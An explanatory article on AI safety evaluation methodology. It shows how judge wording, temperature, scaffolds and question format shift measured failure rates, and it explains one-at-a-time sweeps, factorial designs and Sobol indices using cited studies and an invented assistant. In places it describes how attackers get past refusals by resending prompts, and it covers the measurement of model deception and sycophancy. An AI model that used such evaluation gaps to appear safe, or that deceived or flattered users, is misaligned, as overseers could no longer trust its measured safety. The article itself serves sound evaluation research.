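# Reporting AI safety evaluations across a range of settings instead of a single base case

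## What a safety score depends on, and what a safety margin is

An AI safety evaluation tests how often an AI system behaves unsafely, or how well it can perform a dangerous task. Most current evaluations concern large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and software agents. Testers give the model a fixed set of requests, grade each response and report the results as a percentage. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use results on what a model can do to decide whether it is safe to deploy.

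A safety score depends on the model and on how evaluators word the requests, which tools they let the model use, how much text they let it write and what rule they use to call a response unsafe. Other reasonable choices would often have produced a different score. Evaluators usually fix one set of choices and publish the result for it. They could instead test a range of choices and publish how the result varies across the range.

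### How a test turns responses into a number

HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, is a typical example. The model under test responds to each request, and a second language model, the judge, uses written grading instructions to label each response harmful or not harmful. The failure rate is the share of test cases in which the system behaves unsafely, so 40 harmful responses out of 400 give a failure rate of 10%. Capability tests work in much the same way, but the testers count solved tasks. They also have to work on elicitation, which means trying to draw out the strongest performance a system can show or, in a test of behaviour, its worst conduct.

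Every step of this involves a choice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, calls the whole set of choices a "protocol": which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the outputs. It advises evaluators to keep the scoring identical across models. It gives them more freedom in how they generate responses, because a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one.

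A setting is anything about a test that can vary while the model stays the same. Many settings are part of the harness, the software around the model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. A configuration is one complete combination of settings. The base case is the configuration whose result the evaluators report as the headline, and the tested range is the set of configurations they test. In many evaluations, the tested range includes only the base case.

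Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested the effect of rewording a judge model's instructions, which most testers treat as a detail. Zhang collected one response from each of six models to every HarmBench request, then had a single judge model grade those same responses under 12 differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. With a pass threshold of 20% or 30%, the wording alone would have determined whether it passed. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 percentage points, so no standard correction would work for every model. Zhang says the disagreement between wordings makes the benchmark under-specified, not necessarily inaccurate, and that only human labels could show which wording comes closest to the truth.

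A safety score also depends on the format of the question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that a model scoring 90% on a test of social bias can score 99% on the same questions without the multiple-choice options. Across the study's benchmarks, changing the format typically moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since a program extracts the answer from a multiple-choice response while a judge model grades free text. The gap reflects the measurement procedure as a whole, and Gringras does not present it as a change in the model's underlying safety.

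### The score as a function

A short formula keeps these things apart:

y = f(s) + ε

Here s is a configuration, and f(s) is the failure rate the test would give for this model under s with an unlimited supply of similar cases. The measured rate is y, and ε (epsilon) is sampling noise from the particular cases and responses. Zhang's notation r(m, p), for the harmful rate of model m under judge prompt p, expresses the same idea with one setting free to vary. The rate f(s) still depends on the judge, so a bad judge makes it wrong however many cases the testers run.

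A base case gives a noisy estimate of f at one point, s₀. More test cases reduce the noise but add no information about f at any other point, which is the problem with reporting a single headline number.

If a model responds harmfully at rate f, the measured rate over n independent test cases has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)/n). *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test with 150 prompts, 75 of which produce a harmful response. The standard deviation is 4.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Commonly used safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, so intervals this wide are common. In AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, proposes statistical models that in many cases quantify this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

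Some noise remains even when testers try to remove it. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each next word. At temperature zero ("greedy" decoding), the model always picks the most likely word, which should make two runs identical. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports two runs of one small open model at the same greedy setting. The unsafe rate was 3.9% in one run and 3.0% in the other on one test suite, and 5.4% and 4.8% on a second. On the first suite, only 63% of the responses matched exactly. The 0.9-point difference on that suite is nearly a third of the lower rate, so anyone comparing two configurations has to check first whether the gap between them is bigger than the gap between repeated runs of the same configuration.

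An evaluation can also easily have settings that the evaluators don't know about. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) fixed the temperature and the maximum response length but left the other sampling controls at the provider's defaults. It did not record the exact model revision, or the numerical precision and hardware the provider used. Its comparison "without" a safety prompt still included a short technical directive that the software appended for one of the two models, and the paper describes the condition accordingly. The paper is unusually honest in disclosing these details in an appendix, since many evaluations have the same gaps and don't report them.

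### Who chooses each setting

A list of settings has no natural end, so it helps to sort them by who does the choosing.

The evaluator picks the prompt template, the judge, the scoring rule and often the temperature. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against one open model under several implementations that a competent researcher might have used, varying the conversation template, the numerical precision and the filter on permitted characters. With a system prompt, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Temperature can also affect results. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the "flip rate" of Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of how often its refusals were inconsistent between runs, rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature one.

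The deployer is the company or person who turns the model into a product. Deployers choose the tools, whether the model can search the web, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. They also choose the scaffold, the part of the harness that breaks a task into steps or hands pieces of it to several copies of the model. Gringras tested one such scaffold, map-reduce. On the same test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, so a result for the bare model would have been a poor guide to either product. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) finds that search access also affects model output, and argues for testing the deployed system. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum,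 an industry association of AI developers, recommends testing both the model and the system around it.

Ordinary users introduce variation unintentionally by writing in many languages, making spelling mistakes and keeping conversations going for hours. Test sets mostly leave this out. Beyer and colleagues describe the common test sets as short, single-turn and in English.

An adversary is a user who looks for a configuration that fails. The adversary can reword a request, translate it, disguise it or send it again. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that repeating a request is often enough to make leading models fail at a temperature of one.

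The analyst makes the last choices, after the responses have been saved. Zhang excluded the 4.6% of verdicts that the software could not read and checked that handling them differently did not change the main conclusions. Gringras's plan lists 29 such choices, including the scoring method. Re-scoring the responses with a simple keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

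The classes overlap. The evaluator sets the temperature during the test, but the deployer sets it in the product. The deployer writes the system prompt, but an adversary may find a way around it. The class that matters depends on who controls the setting in the situation that the decision is about.

The sorting determines how to combine results from different configurations. Ordinary use calls for an average weighted by how often each configuration occurs, since a failure that appears only in very rare conversations does less harm than one that appears in half of them. An adversary who is free to choose the configuration will pick the worst one they can find, so the relevant figure is the maximum of f over all the configurations within their reach. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluations under both intended use and adversarial exploitation, arguing that either alone misses risks.

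The other classes need different treatment. A deployer's choices are known once the product exists, so it makes sense to report a separate result for each configuration that will ship. Averaging across judges or taking the maximum makes little sense, because some judges are wrong. The International Network advises checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. Where several choices by the analyst are equally defensible, readers need to see whether the conclusion holds under all of them.

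### Limits and margins

The limit, L, is the highest failure rate or capability level that decision-makers will accept. The safety margin is the distance between the measured result, y, and the limit, or L − y, judged against the uncertainty of the result.

The term "safety margin" comes from engineering, where it has more than one meaning. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) calls it "a fuzzy term" and distinguishes two distances. The first runs from the plant's predicted behaviour to the regulatory limit, and the second from that limit to the point where a protective barrier fails. The margin of an AI evaluation corresponds to the first, the distance from the result to the limit. The distance from the limit to real harm depends on how the limit was set, so a wide margin gives little assurance if the limit was set carelessly.

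A safety margin has to account for uncertainty because the same measured distance from the limit can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the number of test cases. Suppose the limit is 5% and the measured failure rate is 2%, a distance of 3 percentage points. If the 2% comes from 3 failures in 150 cases, the 95% confidence interval reaches up to about 5.7%, so a true rate above the limit can't be ruled out. If it comes from 20 failures in 1,000 cases, the interval reaches only about 3.1%, which supports a claim that the system stays within the limit in the one configuration tested.

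Going beyond that configuration raises two questions, which mathematical modellers treat separately. Uncertainty analysis estimates how far off the result could be, and sensitivity analysis identifies which settings or assumptions are responsible. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, say that uncertainty analysis should ideally come first. The modeller varies every uncertain input over its plausible range, runs the model many times and looks at the spread of the outputs. In the sensitivity analysis, the modeller then divides that spread among the inputs, to reach statements such as "this input accounts for 70% of the variation". *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) points out that economists often call uncertainty analysis "sensitivity analysis", which causes a good deal of confusion. People making a safety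 decision need the spread, to know whether the result could cross the limit, while engineers who have to fix the system need the causes.

### An invented example

This example uses a hypothetical assistant and made-up numbers. The assistant has a limit of 5% and three settings with two levels each: the conversation is short or long (A), the assistant has no tools or has tools (B), and its system prompt is present or removed (C). This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. For now, we treat the failure rates as exact, with no sampling noise, so y equals f(s).

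| Configuration | Long conversation (A) | Tool access (B) | System prompt removed (C) | Failure rate (%) | Distance to the 5% limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | no | no | no | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| A | yes | no | no | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | no | yes | no | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | no | no | yes | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| A+B | yes | yes | no | 9.0 | −4.0 |
| A+C | yes | no | yes | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| B+C | no | yes | yes | 3.5 | 1.5 |
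| A+B+C | yes | yes | yes | 12.0 | −7.0 |

An evaluator who runs only the base case reports 2.0% and a pass, with an apparent margin of 3 points. The report is true but leaves out the other seven rows, two of which exceed the limit even though each change passes on its own.

Suppose a deployer ships the assistant with tools and keeps the system prompt, and one conversation in ten is long. The average failure rate for ordinary users is then 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 9.0% = 3.15%, which is within the limit. An adversary who knows that failures are more common in long conversations can make every conversation long and get a failure rate of 9.0%.

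## Changing one setting at a time

In a one-at-a-time sweep, an evaluator changes one setting from the base case, runs the test again, and restores that setting before changing the next. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) describes this as the most popular form of sensitivity analysis in the modelling literature and argues against it. Its objection matters a good deal for safety margins, but sweeps have also produced some of the clearest evidence that safety scores depend on details of the test.

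### Running a sweep

The evaluator first fixes the base case and measures its failure rate, then chooses the levels to test for one setting. Tool access has only two levels, on and off, but temperature can take any value from zero upwards, so its levels should cover the values that deployers will use. The evaluator reruns the whole test at each new level, keeping every other setting at its base level, and then resets the setting before changing the next one.

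The hypothetical assistant from the previous section needs four runs: the base case, and one run each with long conversations (A), tool access (B) and no system prompt (C). The results fit in a table of ranges.

| Setting | Failure rates (%) | Width of range (points) | Distance from the worse level to the 5% limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation length (A) | 2.0 to 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| System prompt (C) | 2.0 to 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
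| Tool access (B) | 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A tornado chart shows the same numbers as horizontal bars, one for each setting. Each bar runs from the lowest failure rate to the highest. The longest bar goes at the top, so the stack narrows towards the bottom like a funnel cloud. A vertical line marks the base case. In a safety test it makes sense to draw another line at the limit, which none of the bars comes near in this case.

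A one-at-a-time sweep of k two-level settings takes k + 1 runs. Ten such settings need 11 runs, compared with 1,024 for every possible combination. Each extra level of a setting adds one run. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for engineering simulations, gives the same k + 1 count for a similar method in which the modeller changes each input slightly from its base value.

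Each of those runs is a full test with its own sampling noise. With 1,000 independent cases per run, the difference between failure rates of 2% and 3% has a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98/1000 + 0.03 × 0.97/1000), or about 0.7 points. Chance alone could easily produce a one-point gap, and reducing the standard error to half a point would take nearly 2,000 cases per run. Using the same requests in every configuration usually reduces the standard error too, because requests that are hard in one configuration tend to be hard in the others.

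Every comparison also relies on the same measurement of the base case. If the assistant's base case came out at 2.6% by chance, long conversations would seem to add only 0.4 points and tools would seem to make the assistant slightly safer. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore spend more of it on the base case than on any other configuration.

### Temperature and random seeds

Temperature is an obvious setting to vary, since deployers choose it freely and many benchmarks fix it without comment. *The Instability of Safety* (December 2025, since revised) tested four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful prompts. Each prompt ran at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five random seeds at each temperature. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so each one gave a fresh draw under the same conditions.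 A judge model sorted the 70,080 responses into refusals, partial help and full compliance. The models had no system prompt, and each response was capped at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

A prompt "flips" at a given temperature if its five responses don't all get the same label. On average across the four models, 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

Some of those flips came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. The judge was running at its default temperature of 1.0, so the models under test were not the only source of randomness. The three-way labels also raised the number of flips. Across all 20 runs of each prompt, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted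 as refusal.

A flip rate also differs from a failure rate. Gemma 3 12B flipped on the fewest prompts of the four models (18.4% over the 20 runs) but refused least often, 78.5% of the time. Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5% of the time and flipped on 27.7% of prompts. In the paper's first version, Llama 3.1 8B fully complied least often at the highest temperature, probably because its output there was less coherent. An evaluator can therefore use the flip rate to judge how far to trust the verdict on an individual prompt, but not whether the model's failure rate is above or below a limit.

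### Whether three samples are enough

Most benchmarks take one response per prompt. Using the Llama 3.1 8B responses, *The Instability of Safety* estimates that this misclassifies about 7.6% of prompts. It recommends at least three samples per prompt, which raises agreement with the full set of 20 responses to 95%.

Those figures pool all four temperatures, whereas most benchmarks use only one. At temperature 0, a single sample agreed with the five-seed result for 98.7% of prompts, so extra samples added little. At temperature 1.0, a single sample agreed for 90.3% of prompts and three samples for 94.8%. The revised paper recommends more samples at higher temperatures, and all five seeds at 0.7 and above. But the experiment can't show whether five seeds are enough, because it uses the five-seed result as the standard for agreement.

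For a safety claim, the bigger problem is how the paper defines "misclassifies", because it treats the majority label as the truth about each prompt. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request one time in ten. The majority label is "refuse", and three samples will nearly always produce that label, so the paper would count the prompt as correctly classified. Taking more samples only makes that result more likely.

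If the model complies with probability p on each attempt, the chance that three independent samples contain no compliance is (1 − p)³, which is 73% for p = 10%. At that rate, an evaluator would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

An attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly. The paper found at least one full compliance in 454 of its 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, or about 13%. An attacker would need about two attempts on average for half of those 454, and five or fewer for 69%. In the other 31%, the model complies less than once in five attempts, so three samples would usually miss the compliance.

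One response per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, because prompts that usually fail but happened to pass tend to be offset by prompts that usually pass but happened to fail. With a budget of 3,000 responses, evaluators can measure the average more precisely by running 3,000 different prompts once than by running 1,000 prompts three times each, if they can find that many good prompts. Three responses per prompt are therefore more than they need to estimate an average over ordinary use, but far too few to support a claim that a determined user won't get past the model's safeguards.

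### Rewording the judge's instructions

Concern about wording goes back to 2023, when Sclar and colleagues reported that changing only a prompt's formatting could shift a language model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. In April 2026, Zhang studied the effect of wording on the judge rather than on the model under test, using the 12 sets of judge instructions introduced in the previous section.

Half of the 12 sets tell the judge to break each response into separate claims and check them one by one, and half ask for a single overall verdict. Within each half, some instructions give the judge an expert persona ("You are a senior AI safety evaluator") and others simply state the task. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four resulting types. Versions of the same type differ only in surface wording, so Zhang can compare the effect of rewording with the full swing, the gap between the highest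 and lowest rates.

| Model tested | Lowest and highest harmful rate (%) | Swing across all 12 sets (points) | Largest swing within one type (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 to 37.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 to 26.6 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 to 21.9 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 to 17.7 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 to 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 to 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
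| Mean | | 13.4 | 10.8 |

Rewording alone produced a mean swing of 10.8 points, against 13.4 for all 12 sets together. The deliberate changes mattered much less. Instructions that asked for an overall verdict gave an average harmful rate of 13.6%, against 10.7% for the claim-by-claim ones, and the persona made a difference of 1.5 points. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, since a swing is a gap between extremes and the other figures are gaps between averages. Still, the size of the effect would have been hard to predict from reading the instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 21.1% under the version that opens with "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% under the one that opens with "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level".

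The ranking of the models was more stable than their harmful rates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 sets, though models with similar rates, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed places. The ranking is little help to someone who has to compare one model with a fixed limit, because that decision depends on the rate.

### Finding the fragile part

Sweeps are good at showing which kinds of request produce the least stable results. When Zhang broke the results down by type of request, copyright requests, a quarter of the test set, had a swing of 39.6 points, and no other category exceeded 5.4. *The Instability of Safety* likewise found its least stable prompts among requests for song lyrics and book passages. An evaluator with money for a few hundred human labels would know to spend it on requests like these. Smaller swings can still matter, though. Requests about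 chemical and biological weapons had a swing of 4.3 points around an average rate of only 5.5%, which is large if the limit is close to that average.

Changing one setting at a time also makes it clear what caused a change in the results. Zhang ran a supplementary analysis with three judge models, in which GLM-5 gave an average harmful rate of 14.2% and Sonnet 7.9%. GLM-5 may be the stricter judge, but the wording of its instructions may also have raised its rate. It received only the third version of each type of instruction, and those versions had mostly given higher rates with Sonnet too. Zhang acknowledges that this design can't cleanly separate the two explanations. In the main analysis, only the instructions changed, so Zhang could attribute differences in the rate to them.

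Saltelli and colleagues list this ease of interpretation among the reasons modellers keep using one-at-a-time sweeps. Modellers also trust their baseline and don't like to move far from it, and a simulation is more likely to crash when several inputs change at once. In addition, a thorough analysis may produce a range of results so wide that the person who commissioned it would rather not see it. A developer whose base case has passed comfortably has much the same reason to avoid a thorough analysis.

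A sweep is much better at overturning a safety claim than at supporting one. If changing one setting raises the failure rate above the limit, the claim that the system stays within the limit across the tested range is false, and the evaluator needs no further runs to show this. If the system stays within the limit after each change, the evaluator has good evidence only about the k + 1 configurations tested, which are the base case and the k single changes.

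### What happens away from the axes

The invented assistant passes its sweep. To say anything about several changes at once, the evaluator has to add up the separate effects:

predicted rate = base rate + (change from A) + (change from B) + (change from C)

For long conversations with tools and no system prompt, this gives 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 4.5%, which still passes, but the true rate is 12.0%. The sum is too low because tools and long conversations interact, meaning their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a sweep includes no run with both.

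Adding the effects together is an assumption. An evaluator could just as reasonably assume that long conversations multiply the failure rate by 1.5, tools by 1.25 and the missing prompt by 1.5. The prediction is then 2.0% × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.5 = 5.6%, which fails. Both methods fit the four measured rates perfectly, so the sweep can't be used to choose between them.

The choice of base case matters just as much. If the evaluator had started with long conversations, the system prompt in place and no tools, the base rate would have been 3.0%, and the next run, with tools switched on, would have shown 9.0%. The same assistant would then fail a sweep of the same three settings because the starting point had changed. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) note in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that, in general, local methods give insight only into the location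 the analyst has specified. A base case close to how people will use the product is therefore more useful than one chosen because it is convenient to run.

The problem gets worse quickly as the number of settings grows. Saltelli and Annoni explain this with a geometric argument. Suppose each setting ranges from 0 to 1 and the base case has every setting at ½. The possible configurations fill a square with two settings, a cube with three, and a k-dimensional cube with k. A sweep moves from the centre straight towards each face and never towards a corner, so every point it reaches lies inside or on the largest ball that fits in the cube.

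For an even number of settings k, that ball fills π^(k/2) / (2^k × (k/2)!) of the cube. With two settings this is π/4, or 79%. With ten it is π⁵/(1,024 × 120), or about 0.25%, and the corners, where every setting is at an extreme, are more than three times as far from the base case as the furthest point in the sweep. Saltelli and colleagues point out that even 0.25% overstates the sweep's coverage, because the sweep visits only one line per setting, all crossing at the centre of the ball.

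Many settings in an AI evaluation are either on or off, so coverage is the share of configurations tested instead of a share of volume. Changing one setting at a time from the base case covers 4 of the 8 configurations for three such settings, and 11 of the 1,024 for ten, or about 1%.

The unexplored part may contain nothing dangerous. If the separate effects add up, a sweep is enough to predict every configuration, however small the volume it covers. Some of the corners may also be combinations that no deployer would ship. But an evaluator needs some reason to believe that the effects add up, and a sweep can't show that they do. Changing one setting at a time is still common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% failed to explore their inputs properly.

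The sweep can be improved with few extra runs by repeating it from several random starting points, which is called the Morris method. This takes r(k + 1) runs for r starting points and k settings. Francom and Nachtsheim used 44 runs for a materials model with ten inputs. If a setting has the same effect from every starting point, adding its effect to those of other settings is probably safe. In the invented assistant, switching on tools adds 0.5 points from either starting point with short conversations, but 6.0 or 8.0 points from those with long ones. This spread is a clear sign that the effect of tools depends on something else. Finding out what it depends on, and how strongly, requires a design that deliberately varies the settings together.

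## Testing settings in combination

A factorial design tests settings in combination, so the evaluator can measure their joint effects directly. In a full factorial design, the evaluator chooses a few levels for each setting and tests every combination. For the invented assistant, that means testing all eight rows of its table. The sweep covered four rows, and both configurations that exceed the 5% limit are in the other four.

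### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a setting is the average failure rate over all runs at one level minus the average over all runs at the other. The four configurations with long conversations (A) average (3.0 + 9.0 + 4.0 + 12.0)/4 = 7.0%, and the four with short ones average (2.0 + 2.5 + 3.0 + 3.5)/4 = 2.75%, so the main effect of A is 4.25 points. The same calculation gives 3.75 points for tool access (B) and 1.5 for removing the system prompt (C). In the sweep, tool access looked like the least important setting because it added only half a point. Here its effect is nearly as large as that of long conversations, because half of the runs have long conversations, where tool access raises the failure rate far more.

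The interaction measures that difference. Long conversations raise the average failure rate by 7.5 points with tools (from 3.0% to 10.5%) and by 1.0 point without them (from 2.5% to 3.5%). By convention, the A-by-B interaction is half the gap between these increases, (7.5 − 1.0)/2 = 3.25 points. It would be zero if the effects of tools and long conversations simply added up. The A-by-C, B-by-C and three-way interactions are 0.5 points each.

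When an interaction is this large, the main effects are poor guides on their own. The 4.25 points for long conversations is an average of 1.0 and 7.5, and no deployer would see that average because a product either has tools or doesn't.

A full factorial design needs more runs than the sweep in the previous section, but not more cases. The sweep used four runs of 1,000 cases. If the evaluator spreads the same 4,000 cases over eight runs of 500, every main effect compares 2,000 cases with 2,000 others. Its standard error is about 0.7 points, much the same as in the sweep, and the evaluator can also estimate the interactions with the same precision. However, the rates for individual configurations become less precise because each is based on 500 cases instead of 1,000.

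### Dividing up the variance

Ten two-level settings have 1,023 main effects and interactions, too many to read as a list. Analysts usually summarise them with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variance of the results into a share for each effect. The assistant's eight failure rates have a mean of 4.875% and a variance of 11.42 squared percentage points. With two levels per setting and equal weights, each effect adds the square of half its size to the variance.

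| Source | Effect (points) | Contribution to variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation length (A) | 4.25 | 4.52 | 0.40 |
| Tool access (B) | 3.75 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| System prompt (C) | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| A-by-B interaction | 3.25 | 2.64 | 0.23 |
| Other three interactions | 0.5 each | 0.19 in all | 0.02 |

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, extend the same idea to settings with many levels or a continuous range. The first-order index of a setting is the share of variance that it explains by itself:

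S_A = Var(E[f | A]) / Var(f)

E[f | A] is the average failure rate when A is fixed and the other settings vary. For the assistant it takes the values 7.0% and 2.75%, which have a variance of 4.52, so S_A is 0.40 as in the table. The total index adds every interaction in which the setting takes part:

T_A = 1 − Var(E[f | B, C]) / Var(f)

The total indices are 0.64 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.07 for C. They sum to more than 1 because the A-by-B interaction counts towards both A and B. A setting with a large gap between its first-order and total indices affects results mostly in combination with other settings, so a sweep can easily understate its effect. A setting with a total index near zero barely affects the spread, so modellers often hold it fixed. In a real test, sampling noise also adds to the variance, and an ANOVA puts it in a separate residual share.

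### Running part of the grid

A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the combinations. For ten settings with two levels each, a standard fraction lets evaluators estimate every main effect and every two-way interaction from 128 runs instead of 1,024, provided that interactions among three or more settings are negligible.

Running only some of the combinations causes aliasing, where two effects produce the same pattern in the data and the evaluator can't separate them. Suppose the assistant's evaluator can do only four runs and chooses A, B, C and A+B+C, with failure rates of 3.0%, 2.5%, 3.0% and 12.0%. The estimated effect of removing the system prompt is (3.0 + 12.0)/2 − (3.0 + 2.5)/2 = 4.75 points, which makes it look as important as conversation length. The true main effect is only 1.5 points. The other 3.25 points are the interaction between long conversations and tools,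 which this set of runs adds to the estimated effect of C.

The other half of the grid (the base case, A+B, A+C and B+C) subtracts the interaction instead. It gives −1.75 points, so removing the system prompt would seem to make the assistant safer. Each half also includes only one of the two configurations that exceed the limit. Testing a fraction of the grid is a sensible way to choose which settings to test fully, but it supports a claim about untested combinations only if the evaluator has good reason to think the aliased interactions are small.

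### How large interactions are in practice

Interactions between settings are sometimes negligible. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested all eight combinations of three two-option settings in the instructions for a judge model. The instructions used either the benchmark's own criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, asked for either reasoning followed by a verdict or a verdict alone, and included either a task description about coding or none. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared two models' saved answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, so the study tested quality rather than safety.

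Asking for the verdict alone lowered the candidate model's score by an average of 3.72 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The other two settings each changed it by about a third of a point. The eight averages that Yorke reports imply no interaction above about 0.3 points. Adding up the three separate changes from the default predicts the score with all three to within half a point, so a sweep would have been enough to predict the aggregate score.

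Yorke also ran every configuration at least twice, which few evaluators do. Repeating the default instructions moved the overall score by about one point but changed the win, tie or loss outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Repeating the four verdict-only configurations changed only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes. The noise therefore also depended on the configuration, so an evaluator who had repeated only the base case would have misjudged the noise in other configurations.

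Interactions between a judge and the system under test can be far larger. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on auditing AI systems, had three models hold 120 conversations each and then had each model judge every transcript for deception. The figures are the percentages of transcripts that each judge considered free of deception.

| Judge | GPT-5.5's transcripts | Opus 4.7's transcripts | Grok 4.3's transcripts |
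|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

Replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7 as the judge lowers GPT-5.5's score by 2 points and raises Opus 4.7's by 33. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked their own transcripts first, which could mean they favour their own style, although Grok 4.3 ranked its own second. A fixed correction for a judge's strictness would not repair these scores, because the strictness depends on whose transcripts the judge is scoring.

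### Scaffolds, formats and models

Gringras tested every combination of six models, four deployment configurations and 2,617 test items from four benchmarks. The figures here come from the version of 1 October 2026, which analyses 60,112 scored responses. Earlier versions reported the full 62,808 observations (6 × 4 × 2,617). The October version excludes 2,696 of them, including 2,000 sycophancy responses that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro when the design called for Gemini 3 Pro, so Gemini's sycophancy results are missing.

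The benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and refusals (XSTest with OR-Bench, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe). In the first configuration, the model answers directly. In the second, ReAct, it can alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. The third adds a critic, a second copy of the model that reviews the answer. In the fourth, map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

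With everything else pooled, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. The first two scaffolds each lowered the safe rate by less than a point, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for calling a difference negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Results varied a great deal between models, which these averages don't show.

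| Model | Safe when answering directly (%) | Change under map-reduce, all benchmarks (points) | Change under map-reduce, sycophancy only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | +0.8 | no data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

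Map-reduce changes the pooled sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, because Opus's loss and Llama's gain nearly cancel. A developer who read only the pooled figure would conclude that map-reduce is harmless on sycophancy, which is badly wrong for Opus.

Results also differ between benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points and raised the refusal score by 8.4. GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%), but Llama 4 also refused fewer unsafe ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%). Three-quarters of the items in the refusal benchmark are harmless requests, so the score can rise even when a model becomes more willing to help with dangerous ones.

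Part of the loss under map-reduce comes from an interaction between the scaffold and the question format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the step that splits up the question usually drops the answer options before passing the parts to copies of the model. Gringras put the options back on 200 questions, which recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, between 40% and 66% for three other models, and none of it for Llama 4. Adding the options also changed the copies' prompt, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of format from that of reasoning. Whatever the cause, anyone who runs these models under map-reduce on these tests will measure the lower scores.

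A smaller study in the same paper tested format and scaffold in combination, using 220 questions in matched multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The scaffold gave the whole question to three copies of the model and combined their answers. Of 1,100 multiple-choice responses, 772 were safe or correct with the scaffold and 772 without it. The open-ended figures were 837 with the scaffold and 843 without it. Scores were about 6 percentage points higher in the open-ended format with or without the scaffold, so there was almost no interaction between format and this scaffold.

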